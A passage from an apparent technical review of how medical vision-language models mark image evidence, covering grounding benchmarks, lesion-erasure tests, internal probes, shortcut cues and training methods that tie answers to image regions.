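The models in MedGround-Bench have at most 12 billion parameters, and larger models draw more accurate boxes. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had a mean IoU of 0.24 for named organs, Gemini 3 Flash 0.20 and GPT-5.1 0.16. All three models gave a valid box almost every time, so formatting does not explain the errors. Only 18% of GPT-5.5's boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, and typical mistakes included boxing a whole organ when the target was a small lesion. A larger model asked for its own evidence might do better than the 8.2% on ImaGenome, but its boxes would probably still be too inaccurate to show which part of an organ mattered.

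Tissue slides are harder still because they are so large. *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a pathologist's description of a finding and asked them to locate it on the slide. The models could zoom in before answering, and the software fixed the size of the box, so only its position could be wrong. The best mean IoU was still below 0.09, lower than that of a simple rule based on the centre of the image. Yet leading open models could combine evidence that someone else had found, choosing the right conclusion over 93% of the time when given the pathologists' written findings.

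In both tests the user names or describes the target. *RAPTOR+* (2026) comes closer to asking the model to mark its own evidence, though it used cancer referral documents instead of medical images. Models had to extract information from the documents and box the passage that supported each item. Claude Opus 4.6 read the documents accurately and drew boxes for 81.9% of the items, but almost all the boxes were in the wrong place. According to the paper, this is worse than giving no box, because a clinician checking the item would look at the wrong part of the page.

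### Erased findings and current models

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, with edits similar to those used for MedGround-Bench. In each of 219 images with a lesion, Gurram used LaMa, an image-filling tool, to replace the lesion with tissue resembling its surroundings. As a control, Gurram used LaMa to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. The models then answered the same question about each version.

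When the lesion was intact, the models answered correctly 83–89% of the time. When it had been erased, they still reported it in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of cases. Instructions to be cautious, solved examples and longer reasoning did not solve the problem. In a smaller test of three of the models, the rate of these false reports stayed between 37% and 66% under every setting.

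The control is needed because a model can avoid such errors by denying everything. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions, but it also answered correctly on only 14% of the images in which the lesion was intact. Gurram therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

sensitivity gap = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | control edit)

"Refers" means that the model leaves the decision to a doctor. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same response and 1 for a perfect model. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap of the nine models, 0.47, and GPT-6 Astra had 0.31.

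Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers, because the edits did not always remove the finding. Two trainee doctors, who did not know which images were edited, reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%). They also reported it in 23 of 64 readings of images that never had a lesion, so a reported finding does not always mean the edit failed. The colonoscopy results are more convincing, because the doctors reported a polyp in only 3 of 12 readings of erased images, close to the 2 of 12 for healthy ones. The nine models together reported 96% of the intact polyps and still reported 45% of the erased ones.

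The doctors' readings also raise a concern about MedGround-Bench, because Xiong and colleagues describe no such check. They call an answer "ungrounded" if it fails an edit test, but a model that still says "yes" after an incomplete edit may be right. RadEdit is a different tool, so the 54.7% does not apply to MedGround-Bench. An incomplete edit would also usually cause a case to be discarded, not wrongly kept, so it affects the share of ungrounded answers more than the scores of the attribution methods. Better editors could reduce the problem. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes one that follows written instructions and uses a map of the target region to avoid changing the rest of the X-ray.

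Gurram's models could mark the evidence for each answer with a box. The paper defines a score for correct answers whose box has an IoU of at least 0.3, but doesn't report this score for the nine models. It also describes a more direct check on such boxes, using a system that Gurram built from several smaller components. When the system reported a lesion and boxed it, one component erased the contents of the box and reran the question. This component withdrew about 80% of the reports after the erasure, but kept about 95% after a control edit elsewhere. Most of the boxes therefore contained something that the repeated answer depended on. However, the check rarely caught a false report, because the component that wrote the first answers seldom attached a box when it reported a lesion that wasn't there.

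## Why outlining and deciding come apart

A model can mark one region while its answer depends on another, and researchers have proposed several causes. Some have experimental support in medical VLMs. The evidence for the others comes from image classifiers or everyday photographs, so applying it to medical VLMs is conjecture.

### Similar attention, different information

Zhao and colleagues tested whether wrong answers come from where a model attends or from what it retrieves there. They used pairs of liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI scans. Each pair shows the same patient without and with an injected contrast agent, which makes many tumours stand out. The anatomy in the two scans lines up, so each patch of one has a counterpart in the other.

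After fine-tuning on both plain and contrast scans, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma answered the same question about each scan in a pair, such as whether the liver contains one lesion or several. The main test included only questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan. Even in these cases, the attention maps for the two scans were similar. On brain and breast MRI, their average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.74, where 1 means the same pattern.

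The researchers then replaced either the attention weights α or the values v in every layer of the decoder. For the plain scan, the two swaps change the attention output as follows:

weights swapped: Σⱼ αⱼ(contrast) vⱼ(plain)

values swapped: Σⱼ αⱼ(plain) vⱼ(contrast)

They also ran the swaps in the opposite direction, putting weights or values from the plain scan into the contrast scan. The table gives the changes on liver CT, in percentage points. "Probability" is the average probability of the correct answer.

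| Model and swap | Plain scan: accuracy | Plain scan: probability | Contrast scan: accuracy | Contrast scan: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, weights | +22.4 | +1.4 | −8.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, values | +37.6 | +5.5 | −24.9 | −4.7 |
| MedGemma, weights | +34.8 | +1.8 | −12.3 | −0.8 |
| MedGemma, values | +57.8 | +3.7 | −32.1 | −4.7 |

Swapping the values had the larger effect in every comparison, including those for the brain and the breast. The exact attention weights mattered less. When Zhao and colleagues added the higher of two levels of noise to the plain scan's weights, Qwen3-VL's gain from the contrast values fell only from 37.6 to 32.1 points.

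The choice of cases makes the gains in accuracy look more impressive than they are. Every answer from the plain scan was initially wrong, so accuracy could only rise, and any disturbance that changes answers will correct some of them. Zhao and colleagues also tested the opposite cases, in which Qwen3-VL was right about the plain scan and wrong about the contrast scan. Swapping in the contrast values then lowered accuracy on liver CT by 42.7 points, and swapping in the weights lowered it by 26.5. The values therefore seem to shift the answer towards the one the model gives for the other scan, whether or not that answer is correct. Swapping in values from an unrelated patient would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

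The average probability of the correct answer changed far less than accuracy did. This would make sense if many answers were close calls. Raising the correct option's probability from 48% to 53% can turn a wrong answer into a right one while adding only five percentage points.

The experiment shows that the information a model retrieves can matter more than the exact distribution of its attention. Zhao and colleagues compared the two attention maps with each other but not with the lesion, so they did not show that the model attended to the right place, and both maps might have missed the lesion. A plain scan may also show the lesion so faintly that there is little information to retrieve.

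Studies of everyday images do compare attention with the correct region. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that attention to the correct region was about equally strong whether the model answered rightly or wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, again for both right and wrong answers. In one example from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "4" when shown an Audi logo with five rings instead of the usual four, although its attention in the last layer was strong on all five. The paper attributes such errors to memorised knowledge, which resembles the textbook descriptions of blood cells.

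Attention still matters, however. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) gradually reduced the attention weights on the region needed for the answer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and accuracy clearly fell. So a model may need to attend to the right region to answer correctly, but may still answer wrongly when it does.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can also hold information about a finding that never appears in its answer. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked several VLMs whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and all 432 without one. Both models gave fluent reasons, such as that the lungs were well expanded. On a second dataset, both missed even the 144 largest pneumothoraces.

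Kale and Bajwa then looked for the finding inside the two models with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. For an internal vector h, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts only w and b, not the VLM. If the score separates X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without, h must contain information related to the label. The probe recovered such information from the models that never reported a pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failure comes partly from a weaker internal representation and partly from how the model turns that representation into an answer.

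When a pneumothorax was present, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.026, lower than for any of the other six findings, so the model was not simply undecided. Its architecture does not explain the failure either, since Lingshu-7B, a medical version of the same model, detected 67% of the pneumothorax cases.

A probe can succeed by detecting something that accompanies the finding. Many of the X-rays in the first dataset show a chest drain, and Qwen2.5-VL reported one in 52.7% of a sample of 150 positive cases. A probe trained on these images could be detecting the drain instead of the air around the lung.

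Other studies also found a gap between models' internal information and their written answers. In *MedProb* (2026), probes were more accurate than written answers mainly on simple visual questions, such as which organ an image shows. *MedProb* attributes this to the model over-interpreting the image as it writes and reasoning its way to a wrong answer. Where the probe also failed, the paper attributes the error to how the model encodes the image. The comparison favours probes, though, because they learn from labelled examples. With only 50 examples, probes exceeded 71% accuracy on all three models tested.

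Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, placed probes throughout 14 medical VLMs, from the image encoder to the last decoder layer. The written answer's accuracy rarely matched the last probe's; it was sometimes lower and occasionally higher. In some models, probe accuracy fell sharply at the first decoder layer and then recovered, so information can also become harder to use before the model writes its answer.

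A model could use information of this kind when it outlines a structure but not when it answers a question. That would explain how it can trace a structure and still not use it in a diagnosis. This is a conjecture, because these three studies compared probes with answers, not with outlines.

Conversely, a model can mark the wrong region despite internal signs of the right one. *ConFoThinking* (2026) examined cases in which models wrote incorrect box coordinates. Attention in the layers that combine image and text still favoured the correct region, but it could drift to the wrong box in the late layers, which produce the coordinates. A badly placed box is therefore weak evidence that the model never attended to the right region.

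### Giving the model an outline

*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* (2026) tested whether six general-purpose VLMs use structural information when it is supplied to them. The test used 58 microscope images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign. The models received the image, a black-and-white mask of cell nuclei, or both. Each model classified every case five times under each condition, giving 5,220 answers in total.

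| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 69.4% |
| Mask only | 49.6% |
| Image and mask | 68.0% |

With the mask alone, the models scored below the 55.2% that a program would get by always answering "benign". Adding the mask to the image did not improve scores on average. With the mask added, ChatGPT 5.3 corrected 11 answers but got 42 wrong that it had got right from the image alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 2 of its 290 answers.

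The study concludes that the models fail to integrate spatial structure with visual appearance. But the masks cover only some of the nuclei and contain no information about glands or the surrounding tissue, so they may not be enough for a diagnosis. The study did not test whether a pathologist or dedicated classifier could diagnose the cases from the masks alone. If the masks are not enough, we should expect any model to score near 50%.

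Missing nuclei can matter even when the model has both the image and the mask, although the paper argues that they don't because the mask can only add information. The image already shows the nuclei, so a model that uses them well gains nothing from a partial outline. An incomplete mask can also mislead the model by drawing attention to an arbitrary selection of nuclei. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had almost no room to improve, since its accuracy on the images was 99.3%.

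The dataset's images have been public since 2008, so some of the models may have been trained on them, which adds to the uncertainty. The paper argues that Gemini cannot have relied on memory alone, because its accuracy on the masks was only 50.3% even though the file names of the masks, like those of the images, reveal the diagnosis. But a model could have memorised the images without memorising the masks.

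The models had to give a reason for each answer by picking one of five categories. One was "global structure", which the study defined as tissue architecture, including glands. The models chose it for 49.0% of their answers to the masks, although the masks show no glands. A model's reason can therefore sound appropriate to a tissue diagnosis without fitting the image it was given.

The study shows that giving a VLM an outline does not necessarily improve its diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that VLMs ignore structure they could use, and it included no task in which the models drew outlines themselves.

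### Cues outside the finding

A model may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with a diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) gives a typical example in which a hospital with many sick patients stamps its code in the corner of every X-ray. A classifier can learn to use the code instead of the lungs, so it will do well on other X-rays from that hospital and may fail elsewhere. The paper cites Zech and colleagues, who described the problem in pneumonia classifiers in 2018, and DeGrave and colleagues, who found in 2021 that COVID-19 classifiers had learned differences in how hospitals took their X-rays.

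A model that relies on a shortcut could outline the lung accurately when asked, yet base its diagnosis on a letter in the corner of the image.

*Mask of truth* (2024) tests for shortcuts by training and testing classifiers on X-rays with either the lungs or everything else hidden. A classifier that can still detect a lung disease with the lungs hidden must be using other information, which can include the edge of the hidden area. For example, a black shape that follows the lungs also shows the width of the heart between them, which helps a classifier detect an enlarged heart. Enlarging the hidden area, as *Mask of truth* also does, makes this clue less precise.

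Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for shortcuts inside vision transformers. In one transformer, one attention head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre of the image in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text in that corner with matching tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and hardly changed in the others.

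But this head had little effect on the diagnosis. In a classifier fine-tuned on chest X-rays, disabling it changed 4.9% of the predictions for affected images and 5.2% for the others. Disabling two other suspicious heads as well changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must carry the same information about the text. A simpler explanation is that the classifier's diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. An attention map that highlights the corner of an image therefore doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, any more than highlighting the lung would prove that its reasoning was sound.

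More recent work suggests that shortcuts remain a problem. *RoentMod* (2025) edited real chest X-rays and found signs that leading diagnostic models use shortcuts. It suggests that training a model on many findings at once encourages shortcuts, because a cue such as the patient lying down accompanies many serious illnesses and is easier to learn than the signs of each one. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes to the image encoder of a medical vision-language system and concluded that shortcuts emerge at different depths. *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes a related problem, "spatial collapse", in which a network condenses local signs of disease into a description of the whole image and loses their locations.

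None of these experiments tests a VLM that writes answers. Kale and Bajwa's results come closer, and they suggest that a model may not use every shortcut available to it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported chest drains about as often as MedGemma-4B did. A drain is a strong hint that the patient has or recently had a pneumothorax, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not use it to answer "yes".

So shortcuts are a well-documented problem in image classifiers and a plausible one in VLMs.

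### Training for masks and answers

Models that both outline and answer are usually trained on two separate scores. In *RadDiagSeg-M*, Li, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained their model to minimise a weighted sum of a text error and a mask error. As with the brain tumour networks that Nguezet and colleagues trained, this objective does not require the diagnosis to depend on the masked area. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained models base a diagnosis on something else, but most have tested whether learning to segment makes the answers better or worse.

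Early results suggested that training a model to outline image regions severely damaged its ability to answer questions. *LIRA* (2025) lists scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, for models trained on both tasks. LISA scored 0.4, PixelLM 17.4 and GLaMM 36.8, while LLaVA-1.5, trained only to answer questions, scored 68.5. Scores near zero probably reflect a lost habit of answering in words as well as lost understanding, since a model that replies to every question with a mask gets no credit for what it recognises in the image.

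Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. *Qwen3-VL-Seg* (2026) first trained Qwen3-VL-4B mainly to segment everyday images, then trained it further on a mix of segmentation, general questions and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Original | After segmentation training | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (questions from university subjects) | 67.4 | 63.4 | 66.2 |
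| InfoVQA (infographics) | 80.3 | 75.2 | 81.4 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 84.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| MMBench (general image understanding) | 83.9 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Segmentation training lowered most scores by a few points but raised the MMBench score. Mixed training recovered much of the loss, except on AI2D. Some of the recovery may come from the additional training on questions rather than a better balance between the tasks.

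Other experiments found little or no harm. In *Decoupled Seg Tokens Make Stronger Reasoning Video Segmenter and Grounder* (2025), removing any one dataset from the training mixture, including the segmentation data, did not lower question-answering scores. *Better, Stronger, Faster, and Broader* (2026) kept answers close to the original model's level by mixing the tasks, and reports preliminary evidence that segmentation training made the model's internal attention more useful for other visual tasks. *Robust Reasoning Segmentation for Open-World MLLMs without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) avoids the conflict by adding a segmentation part to a frozen VLM, so the VLM's answers do not change.

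The mix of training data also affects how well medical models perform. When Li and colleagues raised the share of ordinary questions in the last stage of training from 20% to 40%, the F1 score for diagnosing chest X-rays rose from 0.812 to 0.885. They think the extra questions kept the model from losing its language abilities.

*MedSIGHT* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of diagnosis and outlining. Its test, DiagSeg, has 1,655 questions in which a model must name an abnormality and then segment it. The diagnosis score is recall, which here means the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's reply.

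| Model | Diagnosis (recall) | Outline (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| LaSagnA | 4.4% | 0.182 |
| MedPLIB | 13.1% | 0.318 |
| LISA | 14.1% | 0.318 |
| LISA++ | 15.1% | 0.138 |
| GLaMM | 16.9% | 0.110 |
| OMG-LLaVA | 18.3% | 0.111 |
| MedSIGHT | 58.9% | 0.699 |

Among the six older models, the three with the best diagnosis scores have the three worst outlines. This is weak evidence about how the two abilities relate in general, because there are so few models and all of them are poor at diagnosis. MedPLIB's results on skin images are stronger evidence. It outlined most lesions well, with a Dice of 0.804, but usually failed to name them, with a diagnosis recall of only 29.0%. Chang and colleagues note that segmentation-oriented models such as LISA often return only a mask, so some of the low diagnosis scores may reflect missing answers instead of wrong ones.

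MedSIGHT does best on both tasks, partly because its language model receives features learned from segmentation. A component trained to segment medical images supplies these features as additional tokens that describe regions. When Chang and colleagues removed the tokens from the language model's input, recall on DiagSeg fell from 58.9% to 54.4%, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, fell from 79.9% to 72.8%. But accuracy on a medical subset of MMMU rose from 51.3% to 54.7%, so the features improve answers on some benchmarks but not all.

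Too much segmentation training can make a model's answers worse, but this is avoidable. It is still unproven that separate rewards make a model base its answers on regions other than the ones it outlines. These studies compared only the quality of the model's answers and masks. Testing the claim would require comparing which regions affect the same model's decisions before and after segmentation training.

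### Diagnoses without a single region

Sometimes the outline and the decision differ because no single region could justify the diagnosis. For an enlarged heart, radiologists use the ratio

R = width of the heart ÷ width of the chest

Radiologists commonly call an adult's heart enlarged if the ratio of its width to the chest's width is above 0.5. A heart 14 cm wide gives a ratio of 0.47 in a chest 30 cm wide, which is normal, but 0.54 in a chest 26 cm wide. The heart could look identical in both X-rays, yet the correct answers would differ. A model that measures the ratio properly also uses the edges of the chest, which lie outside an expert's box around the heart, so comparing its decision-relevant regions with that box would wrongly make the model look unreliable.

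Counting questions raise the same difficulty. In one question, Zhao and colleagues ask whether a liver has no lesion, one or several. If there are two, hiding either should change the answer from "several" to "one". If there are three, hiding any one should leave the answer unchanged, so occlusion would miss all three, just as it can miss an effusion that appears on both sides. The answer "one" also depends on the rest of the liver having no lesions. An answer such as "no pneumothorax" depends entirely on a finding being absent, so there is nothing to outline.

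Other diagnoses depend on an overall pattern. In the breast tissue study, the models' output listed global structure as the reason for 78.6% of the benign images they classified correctly. Pathologists do judge how glands are arranged, which a box around one gland cannot show. But the same reason also appeared for 83.6% of the malignant images the models misclassified as benign, so it seems to accompany the label "benign" whether or not the label is right. Shuffling squares of the image would be a better test of whether the models use the arrangement, because shuffling disrupts it.

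Some VLMs may even detect widespread signs more easily than local ones. In Kale and Bajwa's study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B performed at chance on five of the seven findings, including nodules and pneumothorax. The other two findings were an enlarged heart and infiltration, a hazy change that can cover much of a lung. The models' overall scores imply that they averaged about 56% and 62% accuracy, respectively, on those two. Two findings are too few to establish a pattern, and the models could be relying on shortcuts for both.

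When a diagnosis is based on a ratio, researchers could edit the two measurements separately. If a model's answer changes when they widen the heart but not when they narrow the chest by a matching amount, the model is using only the heart's size. A heatmap centred on the heart could look the same whether the model used the ratio or the heart's size alone.

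## Methods that tie answers to image regions

Ordinary training does not connect a model's outlines to its answers. Researchers have tried to connect them by blocking attention to parts of the image, by making the model find a region before it answers, and by changing what training rewards. They usually judge the result by accuracy, which can improve for many reasons, so a gain doesn't show that the answer now depends on the marked region.

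### Blocking attention outside a region

VGRefine is the correction that Liu and colleagues proposed after their VGMED comparison of medical images and photographs. It changes attention while the model runs and needs no training. They applied it to HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B in three steps:

1. Rank the attention heads in all layers by how closely their maps match the boxes around objects in COCO photographs, and keep the best 20. This happens once, in advance. Using photographs keeps the medical test data out of the choice.
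2. For each medical image and question, average the maps of these 20 heads and discard the weakest half of the patches. The remaining patches form a mask.
3. In layer 16, multiply the attention weights from the question's tokens to the image tokens by the mask, so that these tokens read nothing from the discarded patches.

The table gives the percentage of closed questions answered correctly. ViCrop, the cropping method from *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, uses the model's attention to choose an area to enlarge.

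| | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA | PMC-VQA | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 65.3 |
| With ViCrop | 68.9 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 65.5 |
| With VGRefine | 71.2 | 76.9 | 67.6 | 56.2 | 68.4 |

Liu and colleagues argue that such consistent gains mean poor visual grounding was limiting the model's performance. But their comparison lacks a control that blocks the same number of patches at random, which would show whether it matters which patches the mask keeps. The average stayed between 68.0% and 68.5% whether they discarded the weakest 30% of patches or the weakest 90%. The top tenth of patches may contain everything the model needs, or the model may get the remaining information in some other way.

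VGRefine makes it harder for the model to use the discarded patches but doesn't prevent it. The question's tokens still attend to the whole image in the layers before and after layer 16, and the image encoder has already mixed information between patches.

Liu and colleagues do not report how well the refined maps overlap with expert regions, or whether hiding those regions changes the answers more than before. Five clinicians compared the original and refined maps for 20 cases without knowing which was which, and found the refined map more reasonable and trustworthy in 76% of cases. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but removing the weakest half of a map would probably make it look cleaner even if the model's answers had stayed the same.

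### Finding a region before answering

A locate-then-answer system first identifies a region and then uses it as additional input for the answer. *V2T-CoT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that locates relevant areas automatically, feeds them back as attention to those regions, and writes out its reasoning with the answer. *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead supplements each training image with a copy segmented in a single colour, a copy segmented in several colours and a masked copy.

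VividMed, the report-writing model by Luo and colleagues, writes a phrase such as "right lower lobe" first and produces the mask afterwards, so the mask cannot have influenced the phrase. Locating comes first only in training, when the model learns to find and mark named targets, then to answer questions and write reports without marking anything, and finally to write reports with marks. Learning to locate first improved its answers on average.

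*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) describes a test in which models received expert masks for ultrasound, X-ray, endoscopy and CT images. The masks corrected some wrong answers but also led models to get some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Changing how a mask was drawn, but not the location it marked, could also change the answer substantially. A locate-then-answer system can therefore fail even when it finds the right location.

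### Rewards for correct boxes

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to draw better boxes. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. In *MedGround-R1* (2025), a box scores 1 if its IoU with the expert box exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A second reward measures how well the contents of the box match the request.

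A fixed threshold works badly for small lesions, as *MedLoc-R1* (2026) explains. Training depends on each response's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If eight boxes around a small nodule have IoUs between 0.05 and 0.35, all eight earn 0. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing, although some of the boxes were much better than others. MedLoc-R1 avoids this by adjusting the reward to the model's current performance. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) uses a sliding scale instead:

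reward = 1.5 × IoU − 0.5

The best of the eight boxes would now earn 0.025 and the worst −0.425.

Some rewards also handle several findings at once. The reward in *MedMO* (2026) pairs the model's boxes with the expert's and penalises both missed and surplus boxes. But when an image has no expert boxes, the model gets a neutral 0.5, so this part of the reward doesn't discourage it from boxing something in a healthy image. *MedReasoner* (2025) rewards a box and a few key points, which a separate segmenter turns into a mask.

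Training of this kind can greatly improve overlap. SmartPath-R1, whose reward included the Dice score of its masks, scored 0.329 on typed nuclei, compared with 0.036 for the model it builds on. But these rewards measure where the box is, not what the answer depends on. A model that reports a pneumothorax because it detects a chest tube, and then draws a correct box around the rim of air, earns the full reward for both the answer and the box.

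*DeFacto* (2025) calls a correct answer with the wrong evidence "spurious correctness". On the original image, its training gives positive feedback only when both the region and the answer are correct. A correct answer therefore cannot make up for a wrong box, but this rule alone would still reward the model that relied on the chest tube. To reward dependence on the boxed area, training would also have to hide that area and check whether the answer changes. Hard-negative training, which rewards a different answer to a similar image, comes closer to this check but treats the image as a whole.

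### Cropping while reasoning

Other systems let the model examine parts of the image more closely. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and the software crops and enlarges that area and returns it to the model as a new image. *MIRA* (2026) gives a medical model tools for zooming, drawing boxes, marking points and rotating the image.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026), giving a medical model box, point, rotation and measurement tools as well as a zoom tool did not consistently improve accuracy. The models that could only zoom used the tool 0.43 to 0.51 times per question on average, so they must have answered at least about half of the questions without zooming in on any region.

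When a model does crop, it often keeps the full image too. For example, the zoom tool in *Learning Where to Look* (2026) adds each crop to a pool of images that still contains the original, so the model can answer from the original without using the crop.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested for this on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large everyday photographs. They let two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, crop and reason as usual. They then replaced each crop with one from a different place, kept the written reasoning, and had the model answer again. In a second test, they kept the crops and inserted mistakes into the reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

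| Model | Wrong crop | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner's method with a new reward | −3.66 | −17.80 |

The first two models answered almost as well with the wrong crops. However, this test may understate the crops' influence, because the researchers kept what the model wrote after examining the original crop. If the model had written "the flag is red", it could answer from that sentence whatever the replacement crop showed. Rerunning the model from the point where it received the wrong crop would account for this indirect influence.

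The researchers trained the third model with an extra reward for crops that are sufficient and small. A crop is sufficient if a separate model can answer the question correctly from the crop alone. Without the reward for small size, the crops grew very large, sometimes to the whole image. With the full reward, GPT-4o could answer from the crops alone in 76% of cases on V\* Bench, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner's crops. But the effect of a wrong crop was still only 3.66 points, and smaller on other high-resolution photographs. A crop can therefore contain all the evidence without the model relying on it.

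### What a forced crop guarantees

The guarantee is stronger if the model that answers receives only the crop. Compare a box drawn after the answer with a forced crop, where I is the image, Q the question, A the answer and b the box:

box afterwards: A = f(I, Q), then b = g(I, Q, A)

forced crop: b = g(I, Q), then A = f(I cropped to b, Q)

In the first case, the model receives the whole image when it answers, so any pixel could affect the answer. In the second, the answering model receives only the pixels inside the box, so changing the rest of the image would not change the answer as long as the box stayed the same.

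This holds only if the software crops the image before the image encoder processes it. Selecting the image tokens inside the box afterwards isn't enough, because those tokens may carry information from the rest of the image. The model that chooses the crop also must not pass any notes to the second model, which could repeat a note such as "suspicious for pneumothorax".

A forced crop limits what the second model can use, but the full image still influences which crop it receives, and that choice can also carry information about the answer. For example, a first model that detects a chest tube might crop to the top of the lung, where air often collects, and the second model might learn to answer "pneumothorax" for such views. A forced crop also does not ensure that the second model uses the crop at all, since a model could answer "yes" for every crop.

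This guarantee can lower accuracy, because a wrong crop removes the evidence. Suppose the crop contains the finding in 80% of cases, and the second model is right 90% of the time when it does and 50% when it does not. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. If the same model would have been right 85% of the time with the full image, cropping has made the system less accurate, even though it improves the answers when the crop contains the finding.

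Cropping also removes context. A crop of the heart leaves out the edges of the chest, so the model can't compare the heart's width with the chest's. If the software scales every crop up to the same size, a normal heart and an enlarged one may appear equally wide. A crop of a single gland doesn't show how the glands are arranged. MedFocus chooses among whole anatomical regions. Using those regions as crops would preserve more context but exclude less of the image.

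A crop can accurately show part of an image and still support the wrong answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a photograph in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A crop of the woman's umbrella is not evidence of the colour of the boy's. A crop showing fluid around the left lung could mislead in the same way if the question were about the right lung. The paper's benchmark, built from everyday images, charts and similar material, tests whether the effect of a piece of evidence shifts to the correct answer when the question changes. The results show that a system's accuracy and its performance on this test can diverge.

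### Counting cells before answering

For questions about quantities, a model can output measurements instead of a region. In *See, Measure, and Reason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a pathology model called ASPECT to do this, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. Given a tissue image and a question, ASPECT first generates 14 special tokens. Training pushes the tokens' internal vectors to match features from two pathology networks and to predict the number of cells of each type. The model then outputs its cell counts, reasoning and answer.

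In the last stage of training, the model received 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.5 for an answer that agreed with its own counts. For example, if its counts implied that lymphocytes were densest in the lower right of the image, it received the bonus for choosing that area, whether or not the counts were correct.

The paper also introduces PathoVernier, a benchmark of 759 questions about cell numbers and densities. Experts reviewed the questions, and the correct counts come from annotated nuclei. The benchmark measures accuracy and "right answer, wrong reason" (RAWR), the share of wrong counts among correct answers with complete counts. A count is wrong if it is off by more than 10%, or by more than one cell when the true count is 10 or less.

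| Model | Accuracy | RAWR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ASPECT | 0.75 | 0.49 |

ASPECT doubled the accuracy of the model it started from. It had an advantage over the others because it trained on similar questions from the same five datasets, though on different images. It also improved on Qwen3-VL-8B by 7 to 17 points on three other pathology benchmarks, which suggests the training helped with more than counting. Still, about half of the counts behind its correct answers were wrong.

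Agreement between the counts and the answer is weaker evidence than it seems. Rewarding only agreement raised it from 94% to 98%, but the answers and counts became slightly less accurate. A model could also reach an answer internally and then write counts that fit it. Altering the written counts and letting the model continue could test whether the answer changes to match.

ASPECT does not draw boxes or crop the image, so it has no overlap score. To test whether ASPECT depends on the image, the researchers supplied the wrong images, and its accuracy advantage largely disappeared. Their main experiments do not test individual regions, but PathoVernier would suit such a test because the position of every annotated nucleus is known. If a question asks which part of the image has the most lymphocytes, one could erase the lymphocytes there and check that the count falls and the answer changes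 to the part with the next highest density.

### Learning from contrast-enhanced scans

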